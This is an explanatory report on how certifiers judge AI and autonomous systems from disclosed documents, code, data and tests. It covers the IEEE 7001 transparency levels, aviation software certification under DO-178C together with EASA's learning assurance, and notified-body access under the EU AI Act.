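# Certifying AI and Autonomous Systems by Disclosure of Their Algorithms and Verification Records

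## What certifiers examine in an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes its own decisions in response to its inputs, with varying degrees of human involvement. Examples include driverless cars and care robots, as well as software such as chatbots and medical diagnosis programs. Before such a system goes into use, someone may have to formally declare that it meets stated requirements. This is called third-party certification when the declaration comes from an organization independent of both the maker and the buyer.

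A certifier cannot follow a system through its working life in advance, so it works from the technical documentation, which is all the documents about the system that the maker hands over. These include the verification record, which shows how the maker checked the system and contains test plans, results, proofs, reviews, and coverage figures giving the share of the system that the tests exercised. From this material the certifier must judge runtime behaviour, meaning what the system does in actual use, with real inputs, hardware and surroundings. Only some claims about runtime behaviour follow from the documents, and most of the difficulty lies in identifying which ones.

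### Who does the certifying

In the simplest arrangement, self-declaration, the maker examines its own product and vouches for it. *FactSheets* (2018) proposed this for AI services, in the form of a supplier's declaration of conformity. One parallel it surveyed is the United States stock market, where the Securities and Exchange Commission requires a company issuing shares to file extensive information about its finances and risks. Investors then judge the stock for themselves, without a rating from an independent body. A self-declaration can be thorough and honest, but the maker is also selling the product it vouches for.

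A customer, such as a hospital group or a defence ministry, may also send its own engineers to examine a product as a condition of purchase. Such a buyer has more reason to look for faults that would cost it money than for faults that would harm a passer-by. It may also have to rely heavily on what the maker tells it. *FactSheets* describes one scheme for certifying outsourced software in which the certificate is based on a questionnaire that the developer fills in.

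A third-party certifier has no direct interest in the sale of the product. In the European Union, notified bodies, which are organisations designated by member states, assess some products before they can be sold. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a scheme that Malta built specifically for AI. The applicant submits a blueprint of its system to the Malta Digital Innovation Authority. A systems auditor, independent of the applicant and approved by the authority, then examines the code, checks whether it matches the blueprint, and reports on how the applicant runs the system. The auditor's team must include specialists in IT audit, cybersecurity and AI.

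Certifiers are themselves assessed through accreditation. Each EU member state has one accreditation body, which assesses certifiers, inspectors and testing laboratories against international standards for competence and integrity, according to European Accreditation, the association of these bodies. Integrity includes impartiality. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, lists possible threats to the impartiality of bodies that certify how companies manage AI, including ownership, shared resources, contracts, and commissions for referring new clients. But accreditation assesses only the certifier, and even an accredited, fully independent certifier may have seen very little of the product.

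Many autonomous systems never go through certification. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey of developers, 24% of the 41 people who answered the question reported that their system had been certified. Asked which standards applied, they named NASA's, a set of security configuration guides, and "an internal standard". The percentage is imprecise because so few people answered, and certification against a company's own standard is hard to distinguish from self-declaration.

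### What a certificate is about

Certifiers and engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specified system is the right one for its intended use. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) expresses these as the questions "is this system right?" and "is this the right system?" A standard on the subject from IEEE (2024), the international engineering association, likewise distinguishes conforming to requirements from satisfying the intended use and users' needs.

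Suppose a floor-cleaning robot's specification requires it to stop for any object taller than ten centimetres. The maker tests it with boxes, chairs and shoes, and it stops every time, so it passes verification. Then, on a hospital ward, it drives over a loop of drip tubing lying on the floor, as the specification allows. More testing against the specification would not have caught this, because the mistake was in the specification. Even a perfect verification record shows only that a system meets its specification, so somebody still has to check whether the specification is right.

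A certificate can also cover a management system rather than a product. A management system is the set of policies and procedures by which a company runs some part of its work. A draft of ISO/IEC 17067, the standard on certification schemes, treats the two kinds of certification in separate annexes. The best-known management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, and certification bodies already offer certificates for it. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that 42001 contains no technical specification for any individual AI system, and that a certified company does not automatically comply with the EU's AI Act. It contrasts 42001 with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, for evaluating a single AI application's fairness, reliability, safety and other qualities and gathering evidence on each.

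A 42001 certificate is some evidence that a company's robot is sound, since a company that reviews its risks on schedule and keeps its records in order is probably more likely to build a sound robot than one that does neither. But the evidence is indirect, because certification assesses how the organisation works and doesn't require anyone to examine the robot.

### What a maker can disclose

At a minimum, a maker can give the certifier a written description of the system's purpose, capabilities, limits, inputs and outputs, and the uses the maker rules out. EN ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is a taxonomy of such information that also covers a system's social and organisational setting and how it stores its logs. A specification is stricter than a description because it states requirements precisely enough to be tested, and without one a certifier has nothing to verify the system against. The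 verification record shows how the maker checked whether the system meets those requirements. A maker may also supply a simulation, a simplified working model of the system that the certifier can run.

Source code is the program as its engineers wrote it. The code of a hand-programmed controller contains the whole decision procedure, so a patient reader can trace which condition leads to which action. Reviewers also assess the code's quality. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out an audit catalogue for machine-learning applications that requires code to meet basic standards of structure, documentation and version control.

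For a system that learned its behaviour from examples, the source code is much less informative. A neural network runs its input through a long series of simple arithmetic operations, using numbers called weights that are set by training rather than written by engineers. There may be billions of weights, and developers usually store them apart from the code. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) calls them "just as essential if not more essential than the code" that runs the network. A certifier who has only the code can see which operations the network performs but not the weights it uses in them. The paper lists five components that determine what a trained network does, provided that training and use are both deterministic. They include the training code, the initial weights and the code that runs the finished model. Four of the five stay fixed once the system is in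 use.

Training data are the examples from which the system learned. A certifier may receive the data themselves or only a description of their contents and sources. How the maker divided the data also matters. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* calls for a test set separate from the data used for training and tuning, since a model will score better on examples it has already seen than on new ones. The fullest disclosure also includes everything needed to repeat the maker's tests: the test inputs, measures of success, software versions and hardware.

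People who work on certification disagree about how much a certifier needs to examine. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that the model itself (its architecture, settings and weights) and a dataset reserved for certification are enough. The certifier can use these to rebuild the model and check that it passes its performance and robustness tests across its intended operating conditions. Since the same training data could produce many different models, tracking that data is, on this view, a healthy internal practice but less critical for certification. The argument covers only models that always give the same output for the same input and that stop learning before they enter service.

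Within those limits the position is reasonable, and it has the advantage of judging the product by its performance. But it relies heavily on the certification dataset. If that dataset contains no night-time images, the model can pass without anyone learning how it performs in the dark. A certifier who knew that the training data contained none either would at least know to be concerned about night-time performance. Winfield and colleagues do want certifiers of learning systems to see details of the training data at the higher levels of disclosure.

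Researchers sort these materials by the kind of access they give an examiner. With black-box access, the examiner can only give the system inputs and observe its outputs. With white-box access, the examiner can also inspect the internals, such as source code or a model's weights and activations (the intermediate values a network computes on the way to an answer). With outside-the-box access, the examiner can learn how the maker built and tested the system from training data, methods, internal results and conversations with staff. One kind of access does not guarantee the others, so an examiner may have all of a model's weights without knowing where its training data came from.

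An examiner's access to a system limits which claims the examiner can check. *Position* (2026) reviewed a range of AI laws and assurance schemes, identified the access that the evidence under each one presupposes, and asked whether an independent verifier with that access could reproduce the claim. Black-box testing was enough for claims about robustness against specified inputs or measures of bias, but even combined with a document review, it was not enough for the claim that a model has no hidden objectives.

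### A scale for transparency

An IEEE working group led by the roboticist Alan Winfield came up with the idea of grading disclosure on a measurable scale. According to an early account of the project, Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2 transparency*, certifiers need technical details of how the system works and verified test results. Winfield and colleagues described the full draft of the standard in 2021. IEEE approved the final version, IEEE 7001-2021, in December 2021, published it in March 2022, and offers it free of charge (IEEE, 2022). The standard covers learning systems and the datasets that trained them, according to the summary of IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021).

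The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behavior, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. The same document can therefore be transparent to an engineer and opaque to a patient, so the working group wrote a separate scale for each of five groups: users, the general public, certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). Level 1 requires features that well-designed systems mostly have already, while some of the upper levels go beyond what engineers could build when the group was writing. Every level is a yes-or-no test of whether the maker can demonstrate the required property.

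At the lowest level, certification agencies need documents showing how the maker verified and validated the system, at minimum a technical specification. Level 2 consists of descriptions of the system and of how the maker validated it. Level 3 adds a high-level simulation model of the system. Above that, Winfield and colleagues describe unnumbered "higher levels" at which a certifier may need the source code, all the materials for reproducing the verification and validation, and, if the system learns, the composition and provenance of its training data.

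A system counts as compliant if it reaches level 1 for a single group. Winfield and colleagues say a bare claim of compliance would therefore be misleading, and they want makers to report the level for each group. The scale also grades what the maker supplies, not how safe the product is, so a dangerous robot with excellent documentation could score well.

### The hospital cleaning robot

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scale with an invented company, nextVac, which makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell a new line to hospitals, clinics and care homes. Before designing the robot, nextVac writes down how transparent it should be to each group, and chooses level 3 for certification agencies. It will also have the robot certified as safe against standards such as ISO 10218, a generic standard for industrial robots. The company already holds a certificate for its quality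 management, which Winfield and colleagues list as information for lawyers and expert witnesses but not for certifiers.

At the lowest level, nextVac's certifier would receive the technical specification and the evidence of checking. It could read that the robot must stop for people and that it did so in the maker's tests, but not whether the robot detects a person by heat, by shape, or by treating anything that blocks a sensor beam as a person. One of these methods might classify a patient lying under a blanket as a person, while another might classify the patient as furniture.

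The level 2 description should settle that. For example, the robot might stop for anything that blocks its beam at shin height. With the description, the certifier understands this rule and knows how nextVac validated the robot, but can judge the robot only on the situations nextVac chose. Those may not show what it does when a bed, a drip stand and a nurse leave it no clear way out.

With the level 3 simulation, the certifier can set up that scene and many variations on it without asking anyone's permission, so the maker no longer chooses all the tests. However, the results are for a simulated robot. If the simulation treats every floor as dry and matt, it won't show what happens when a beam glances off wet, polished linoleum, as it would in a freshly mopped ward.

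nextVac does not plan to go further. If it did hand over the source code and the test materials, the certifier could confirm that the rule in the description is the rule in the program, and could rerun the tests instead of trusting the reported results. It would still not know whether the robot on the ward runs the same program, or whether last month's software update replaced it.

The cleaning robot is an easy case because it has few behaviours and does not learn. The paper's other invented example is harder: a teddy bear called RoboTED, with cameras for eyes and a chatbot for conversation. The bear reaches only level 2 for certifiers, based on a certificate under an electric toy safety standard and some descriptions. The hazards the paper lists for it include a child becoming addicted to the bear and a child believing that the bear cares. The bear's certifier sees less than the cleaning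 robot's, even though the bear's conversation must be far harder to predict than a vacuum cleaner's path.

In discussing the limits of the draft, Winfield and colleagues ask whether a system is transparent if an examiner can look at every part and still not understand how the whole behaves. They give deep neural networks as the likely case and leave the question open. Under their own definition the answer is probably no, because the information must be in a form meaningful to the recipient, and a file of several billion weights is not obviously meaningful to anybody. They also concede that the higher levels of verification and validation for learning systems depend on methods still being researched, and they cite a finding that explanations of a model made people over-confident in it.

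They still defend assessing such systems, arguing that an assessment is useful if it exposes a gap in transparency. That seems right, but the gap changes what the certifier can report. If nextVac replaced its hand-written stopping rule with a trained network, a certifier with full disclosure could inspect the weights and training images and repeat every test with the same result. It could then report how the robot performed in those tests. But if neither the images nor the tests had included a child in a wheelchair, the certifier would have no rule to consult to determine whether the robot would stop for one.

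## How aviation certifiers examine software and its test records

Aviation regulators have examined software for decades, and few industries show a certifier as much before a product goes into use. An international committee wrote the central standard, DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE published as ED-12C. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both recognize it as the way to show that airborne software is acceptable.

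Both agencies approve aircraft and pieces of equipment, not software by itself. The maker uses DO-178C to show that the software is fit for the product it runs in. The standard is largely a list of objectives, such as making sure the source code complies with the detailed requirements, and the maker must hold evidence that it has met each one.

### Criticality levels

Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The answer sets the software's level, from A to E, and the level determines how many objectives apply.

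| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Code coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement and decision, plus MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

Independence here means that someone other than the person who produced a piece of work checks it. That person can be a close colleague, so this is much weaker than the independence of a third-party certifier. Most of the difference between levels A and B, the top two, is in how many objectives require this independence. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independence for twelve more.

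The level depends on what the aircraft uses the software for. In a case study by Holzapfel and co-authors, the level of a neural network that detects and identifies runway signs ranges from D to B across its uses.

### From requirement to code to test

An airliner's spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise after landing to reduce lift, putting the aircraft's weight on its wheels so the brakes can grip. They must rise on the ground and never in normal flight. Engineers might write a software requirement that the spoilers rise when the pilot has pulled the thrust levers back to idle and either both main landing-gear legs carry weight or the wheels are spinning fast. They break this down into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. The programmer writes the code, and a compiler translates it into the form the computer runs.

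For levels A to C, the maker records the links along this chain in both directions. A reviewer can start from the spoiler requirement and find the code that implements it and the tests that check it, or start from a line of code and look for the requirement behind it. If a line has no requirement behind it, it may do something nobody wanted, and the maker has to justify or remove it.

Engineers write the tests from the requirements, not from the code, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If some code never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. At level A, the tests must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

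The spoiler rule has the form "A and (B or C)", and four tests are enough:

| Test | A: levers at idle | B: weight on both legs | C: wheels spinning fast | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests TTF and FTF differ only in A and give different outcomes, so A can change the outcome on its own. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C. That makes four tests, whereas testing every combination would take eight. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions typically needs about eleven tests for MC/DC, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

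But the four tests can miss a simple programming error. If the programmer wrote "exactly one of B and C" instead of "B or C", the code would still pass all four tests, and they would cover the faulty code completely. Yet on an ordinary dry landing, with weight on both legs and the wheels spinning, the spoilers would stay down. Only the combination TTT exposes the mistake. A sensible tester would probably think to test an ordinary landing, but the coverage rule doesn't require it.

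A wrong requirement is harder to catch. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with a spoiler rule close to the one above landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and a shifting wind. The right landing gear touched down about nine seconds before the left, and the wheels did not spin up fast enough on the flooded runway to satisfy the rule's other condition. The spoilers stayed down for those seconds, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions but also cited design features that limited the use of the braking systems. The software had followed its requirement, so tests written from that requirement would have passed with full coverage.

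### What the reviewers see

Reviewers usually examine software in four stages. They look at the maker's plans before much code exists, then the requirements, design and code, then the tests and their results, and finally the finished version with its list of known problems. The maker submits at least a plan, an index identifying the exact version of the software, and a closing summary. The maker keeps the rest of the verification record, which reviewers can inspect, and they trace a sample of requirements through it. In the United States, the FAA authorises employees of manufacturers such as Boeing to do much of this reviewing.

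This is unusually thorough outside-the-box access, but a conclusion about the whole program still depends on which threads reviewers chose to follow and on the maker's honesty about the others.

The record also depends on software tools, such as programs that generate code or measure coverage. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to qualify these tools. According to *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation*, a document from the US aerospace industry's trade association, AIA, qualification aims to assure that a tool performs a process to the same level as a person would. A code generator faces stricter qualification than a coverage tool because it can put an error into the aircraft, while a coverage tool can only fail to reveal one. If someone checks a tool's output in full, the tool may need no qualification.

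EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, applies the same principle to AI tools. Such tools are already appearing in certification. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) lists Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements, among the finalists of an EASA competition.

### Why a trained network breaks the chain

Suppose that engineers trained a neural network on records of thousands of landings to decide when to raise the spoilers. The top requirement would be the same and the program at the bottom would still be ordinary software, but the reasoned steps between them would be missing. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, explains that a designer normally derives each lower requirement from the one above and justifies the step with a rational explanation. The designer cannot do this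 with a learned system. The lowest-level requirement is the network itself, perhaps thousands of weights used in simple arithmetic, and none of them corresponds to the condition "both legs carry weight".

Reviewers can still apply conventional methods to the software that runs the network, but they can trace that software only up to the network's definition. They could therefore establish that the aircraft runs exactly the network the maker trained without having a chain of reasoning that connects that network to the spoiler requirement.

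Coverage also fails for neural networks, because the code that runs a network is mostly a short routine. Every input goes through the same lines and exercises every neuron to some degree, so Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can produce 100% coverage. A network that recognises every landing correctly would get the same score as one with random weights. MC/DC hardly helps, because it examines decisions written in the code, and the routine has very few.

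The loss is greatest for behaviour that nobody intended. The FAA and NASA have been exploring an alternative framework that requires a maker to argue for intent and correctness, which roughly match validation and verification, and for innocuity, meaning that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Tracing deals with much of it in hand-written code, where a line without a requirement stands out, but it can't single out unintended behaviour in a table of weights. The FAA adds that the standard method of listing how each part can fail, and with what effect, is hard to apply because a network's anomalous behaviour may not be identifiable.

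### EASA's replacement: learning assurance

EASA proposes to fill the gap with "learning assurance". The maker must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the trained component meets its requirements, generalises to new inputs and withstands disturbances. The evidence therefore comes from data, training and measured performance rather than lines of code.

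Engineers traditionally draw software development as a V, with the steps from requirements to code down one side and testing up the other. EASA's process adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. The maker sets requirements for the learned component, collects and prepares data, then trains the network and verifies it. Next, the maker converts the network into the version that will run on the aircraft, checks that the conversion has not degraded the network's behaviour, and tests the whole system against the original requirements.

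The conversion matters because training takes place on powerful computers, while the aircraft's computer has limited memory and may use coarser arithmetic. According to the draft industry standard that follows the same process, inspecting individual software or hardware items cannot confirm that the installed network matches the trained one, so reviewers have to assess the match once the network is part of the larger system.

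This scheme depends on the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the component is supposed to work. For a network that reads runway signs, the domain would include distances, viewing angles, weather, lighting and dirt on the camera. Werner, Christensen and colleagues address how to specify this domain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. The maker must then show that its data are complete, accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the domain, and must keep separate sets for training, tuning and testing. It must also document every step from raw data to finished model, so that an auditor can trace a particular version to the data and training run that produced it.

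These records give a certifier far more than the model and reserved dataset that *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* calls for. A reviewer can compare the data collection records with the operating domain and look for conditions missing from the test data.

EASA also expects a quantified bound on generalisation, meaning a limit on how much worse the network will perform on new inputs than on the data its developers used. Such a bound usually applies to the average error, so a sign reader could have a very small average error and still misread the same sign at the same airport every time.

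Even a cooperative applicant may be unable to disclose everything. Networks that process camera images often need graphics processors, and Flaherty reports in *AI certification* that the manufacturers of these chips generally treat the equivalent of a user manual or datasheet as a trade secret. One such chip comes with 650 kilobytes of secret low-level code that controls its power management and other functions. Certifiers cannot examine material that the applicant has never seen, so the current advice is to use programmable chips whose workings developers can document.

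EASA will therefore initially consider only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and none at level A or B. A maker cannot claim a lower level by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system. If nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures around it.

### The joint standard and the FAA's objection

The industry counterpart to EASA's scheme is a single standard with two numbers, ED-324 from EUROCAE and ARP6983 from SAE, a US engineering association. It also uses the W-shaped process and learning assurance, and DO-178C takes over once the maker is ready to implement the trained network as software. The new standard's first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

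The standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, dated the joint committee to 2019 and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE had then just opened the draft to public comment. The committee's current page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a meeting scheduled for 7 December. A supporting document on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

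The FAA takes part in this work but, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is concerned that the draft puts more emphasis on how developers produce a network than on evaluating the network they install. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model and show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include the expected error, the change in output when an input changes slightly, behaviour outside the operating domain, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

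The objection has force because, under DO-178C, process evidence gets much of its weight from tracing reviewed requirements to the code on board. Without that tracing, a well-run training process is only indirect evidence about the network it produced, much as a certified management system is indirect evidence about a robot. But the FAA's measurements are only as good as the data behind them, and judging those data requires the process records, so a certifier probably needs both the measurements and the records.

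Neither regulator has finished its rules. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, proposing general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan reported that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal is supposed to add the general framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation. Bailey (2025) gave its date as 2026 in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*. In June 2026 EASA issued a draft of its third guidance paper, which extends to reinforcement learning and operations with no human present.

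The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects first. It agrees with each applicant on what evidence will count and records the agreement in an issue paper. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA planned drafts of a policy statement and a policy memo by the end of that year and papers on specific uses by early 2026, but set no date for formal advisory circulars. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, though some papers may already have been through public comment.

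The FAA draws a firm distinction between "learned AI", a network that stays fixed in service, and "learning AI", a system that continues to learn in flight. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, with new methods of showing compliance. It treats learning AI as a research topic because no one can check each version of such a system before it operates.

### Learned components so far

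In the best-documented case, which is a small one, the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace trained a compact network to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. It submitted a paper describing the network, its operating domain, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, applicable to several of its equipment standards, on how a maker could demonstrate compliance for this function. This was an agreement on the evidence and did not in itself approve a product. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford, an engineer at Collins, as saying "we proved it could be done." Ford said at an industry panel that the company had worked with the FAA for over a year and that the goal was to test the certification path.

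This case had advantages that most others will not have. The function is at level D, where DO-178C requires neither tracing into the source code nor any measure of code coverage, so the network avoids the two rules it would have most trouble meeting. A poor recommendation mostly wastes fuel, and the pilot can ignore it. Most importantly, the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which engineers can run on as many flights as they like to check the network's answers. A network that detects other aircraft in camera images has no such reference, so people have to establish the right answer for each image.

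The Swiss company Daedalean was developing a network of that kind, a traffic detector to assist single pilots of small aircraft. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that the company expected certification by early 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues later wrote that the first formal approvals under EASA's interim arrangements were expected by the end of 2025. It is not clear that any followed. The paper EASA prepared for September 2026 lists the agency's guidance, research and proposed rules on AI but mentions no approved product, and it describes AI assistance for aircrews as "already being explored".

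## What European law lets certifiers see

In aviation, reviewers routinely trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and covers AI in many industries, gives certifiers less access. A certifier starts with the maker's documents, can then examine the training data and run its own tests, and can examine the trained model only as a last resort. In seven of the eight sensitive areas that the Act lists, the maker doesn't need an outside certifier.

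### Which systems go to an outsider

A system can count as high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. Its use may fall within one of the eight areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Or it may be a product that has its own EU safety law, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of such a product, but only if that law requires a third party to assess the product.

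| Kind of system | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body, or the maker if it has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in the other seven Annex III areas | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in toys, lifts, medical devices and similar products | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
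| AI in machinery, vehicles and aircraft | Whoever each sector's own law requires | Depends on the sector |

A maker that assesses its own system follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. A program that ranks job applicants for large employers, for example, can go on sale before anyone outside the company has read its technical documentation.

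A maker that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act. Makers of biometric systems may use internal control only if they have fully applied such standards, or specifications the European Commission has issued as substitutes. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. If the buyer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public regulator takes the notified body's place.

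For AI in products, the outcome depends on laws that legislators mostly wrote without AI in mind. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped these laws product by product in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. All four work at Germany's accreditation body but write in their own names. They found that when the law governing a product waives outside assessment, the AI Act doesn't class the AI inside it as high-risk. For example, medical software that informs life-or-death decisions is in the highest-risk class of device, but it needs no outside assessment if it is custom-made. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems then don't apply to it, and Jacobs and colleagues call for an urgent correction.

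*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the product route further. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The regulation also removed machinery from the Act's main procedure, which had never covered cars or aircraft. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. The procedure described next therefore does not cover driverless cars, aircraft or factory robots, although they are among the most obvious examples of autonomous systems.

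### The ladder of access

*Annex VII* of the Act, which the European Commission has published online, gives notified bodies their powers. Suppose that in 2028 a company wants to sell a system that compares the faces of fans entering a football stadium with photographs of people banned from matches, and that the harmonised standards are still incomplete. The company then needs a notified body. It may choose which one, but must declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another.

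The body first examines the company's quality management system and then the technical documentation, whose minimum contents are listed in Annex IV. The documentation must explain the general logic of the system and its algorithms, what the system is designed to optimise, and how much the different parameters matter. It must give the main design choices and the reasons for them, including any assumptions about the people customers will use the system on. It must also describe the architecture, the computing resources, and any trade-offs the maker accepted to meet the Act's requirements.

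The maker describes where the training sets came from, what they contain, and how its staff selected, labelled and cleaned them. It must also supply its testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics it used to assess accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination. It must include the test logs, along with test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. Other parts of the file cover cybersecurity, human oversight, risk management, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and accuracy for particular groups of people.

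This is a demanding list, but it includes neither source code nor a model's weights. From the stadium company's file, the body might learn that the network turns each face into a list of numbers and reports a match when two lists are close enough. It might also learn that the company set the threshold low to miss few banned fans, even though this meant stopping more innocent ones, and that false matches were twice as common under floodlights. The body would then know what the company believes about its system and where to look for problems, but it would have no independent evidence for any of it.

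Smaller companies may supply the same information on a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. The design of the form will therefore partly determine how much detail notified bodies receive from these companies.

**Data sets.** Under point 4.3, the body gets "full access to the training, validation, and testing data sets". "Validation" data here means the data that developers use for tuning. The access must be relevant and limited to what the body needs for its task, and it may be remote. The stadium's certifier could count how many faces were photographed at night, compare the numbers for different skin tones and ages, and check whether any test images also appear in the training set. The certifier can use these checks to find out whether a claim about accuracy has a weak basis, but not to learn how the network uses the images. A certifier who works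 through the maker's interface also relies on the maker to have connected all the data.

The body can refuse certification because of the training data alone. If the data do not meet the Act's requirement, the body must explain in its refusal what was wrong with them, and the maker must retrain the system before applying again.

Under point 4.4, the notified body may ask for more evidence or more tests. If the maker's tests don't satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself. For example, it could photograph volunteers at the turnstiles under floodlights and count the false matches. The results would be the first evidence in the procedure that the maker did not produce, and they would support a fairly direct claim about error rates in the conditions tested. While the amendments were still a proposal, the certifier BSI (2026) argued that making designation easier for existing notified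 bodies should not override their obligation to run tests.

Point 4.5 covers access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters. The certifying body must need this access to assess conformity, must have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and must make a reasoned request. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies. Certifiers thus start with outside-the-box access, can then add black-box testing, and can get white-box access only as a last resort.

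The condition is hard to satisfy. If the stadium system fails the body's tests, the body can refuse the certificate without looking inside the system. If it passes, the body will struggle to argue that testing was insufficient. The condition can therefore be met mostly when results are ambiguous or when a requirement is hard to test, such as resistance to an attacker who has studied the network. A body that wants to know whether a system scored well for a bad reason, such as matching scarves as well as faces, may have trouble writing the reasoned request, because the evidence for it would be in the model.

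The rule is a minimum, however, and a maker can volunteer more. The body has some bargaining power because it may withhold the certificate until it is satisfied. It is hard to predict how often it will use that power against a paying client. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have already criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the makers they assess.

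A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and one for AI in a product at most five. Point 4.7 requires the maker to tell the body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The maker first judges whether a change meets that test, since the body can't assess changes it isn't told about. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts changes that the maker planned in advance and described in its original file.

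Point 5 provides some check on this. The body carries out periodic audits of the quality management system, may enter the premises where the maker designs and tests its systems, and may run additional tests on systems it has already certified. Jacobs and colleagues regard this surveillance as essential because a single inspection is inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose workings nobody can see. They argue that an assessor must also examine how the company deals with unexpected behaviour, and must keep checking. Internal control has no equivalent, so the job-ranking program gets neither the first inspection nor the later ones.

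Legislators changed which of these steps apply to AI in regulated products. The original Act applied the rules on data, tests and model access but did not always require an assessment of the maker's quality management. The Commission's proposed amendments would have roughly reversed this. Jacobs and colleagues warned that an assessor could then approve a company's procedures without testing its AI. The final text, published a week after their article, includes both the rules and the quality management assessment, along with the periodic audits. It omits point 4.7, so changes are governed by the product's own law and the Act's general rule that a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

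### Source code for the authorities

Market surveillance authorities are national agencies that check products already on sale and can order them off the market. For most Annex III systems, such an authority is the first outsider entitled to inspect them. It has full access to the documentation and data sets, on terms much like a notified body's. Under Article 74(13), it can also obtain the source code of a high-risk system. It must give reasons for its request, the code must be necessary for assessing conformity, and testing or auditing based on the maker's data and documents must have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

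Under almost the same conditions, a notified body can get the model and its parameters, while the authority can get the source code. The first provision doesn't mention source code, and the second doesn't mention parameters. The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, would have given both bodies the source code. The change makes some sense for notified bodies, since a neural network's behaviour depends so heavily on its weights. But in the stadium system, ordinary code outside the network might decide how many matches trigger an alarm, or discard blurred images before they reach the network, and a notified body has no explicit right to read that code.

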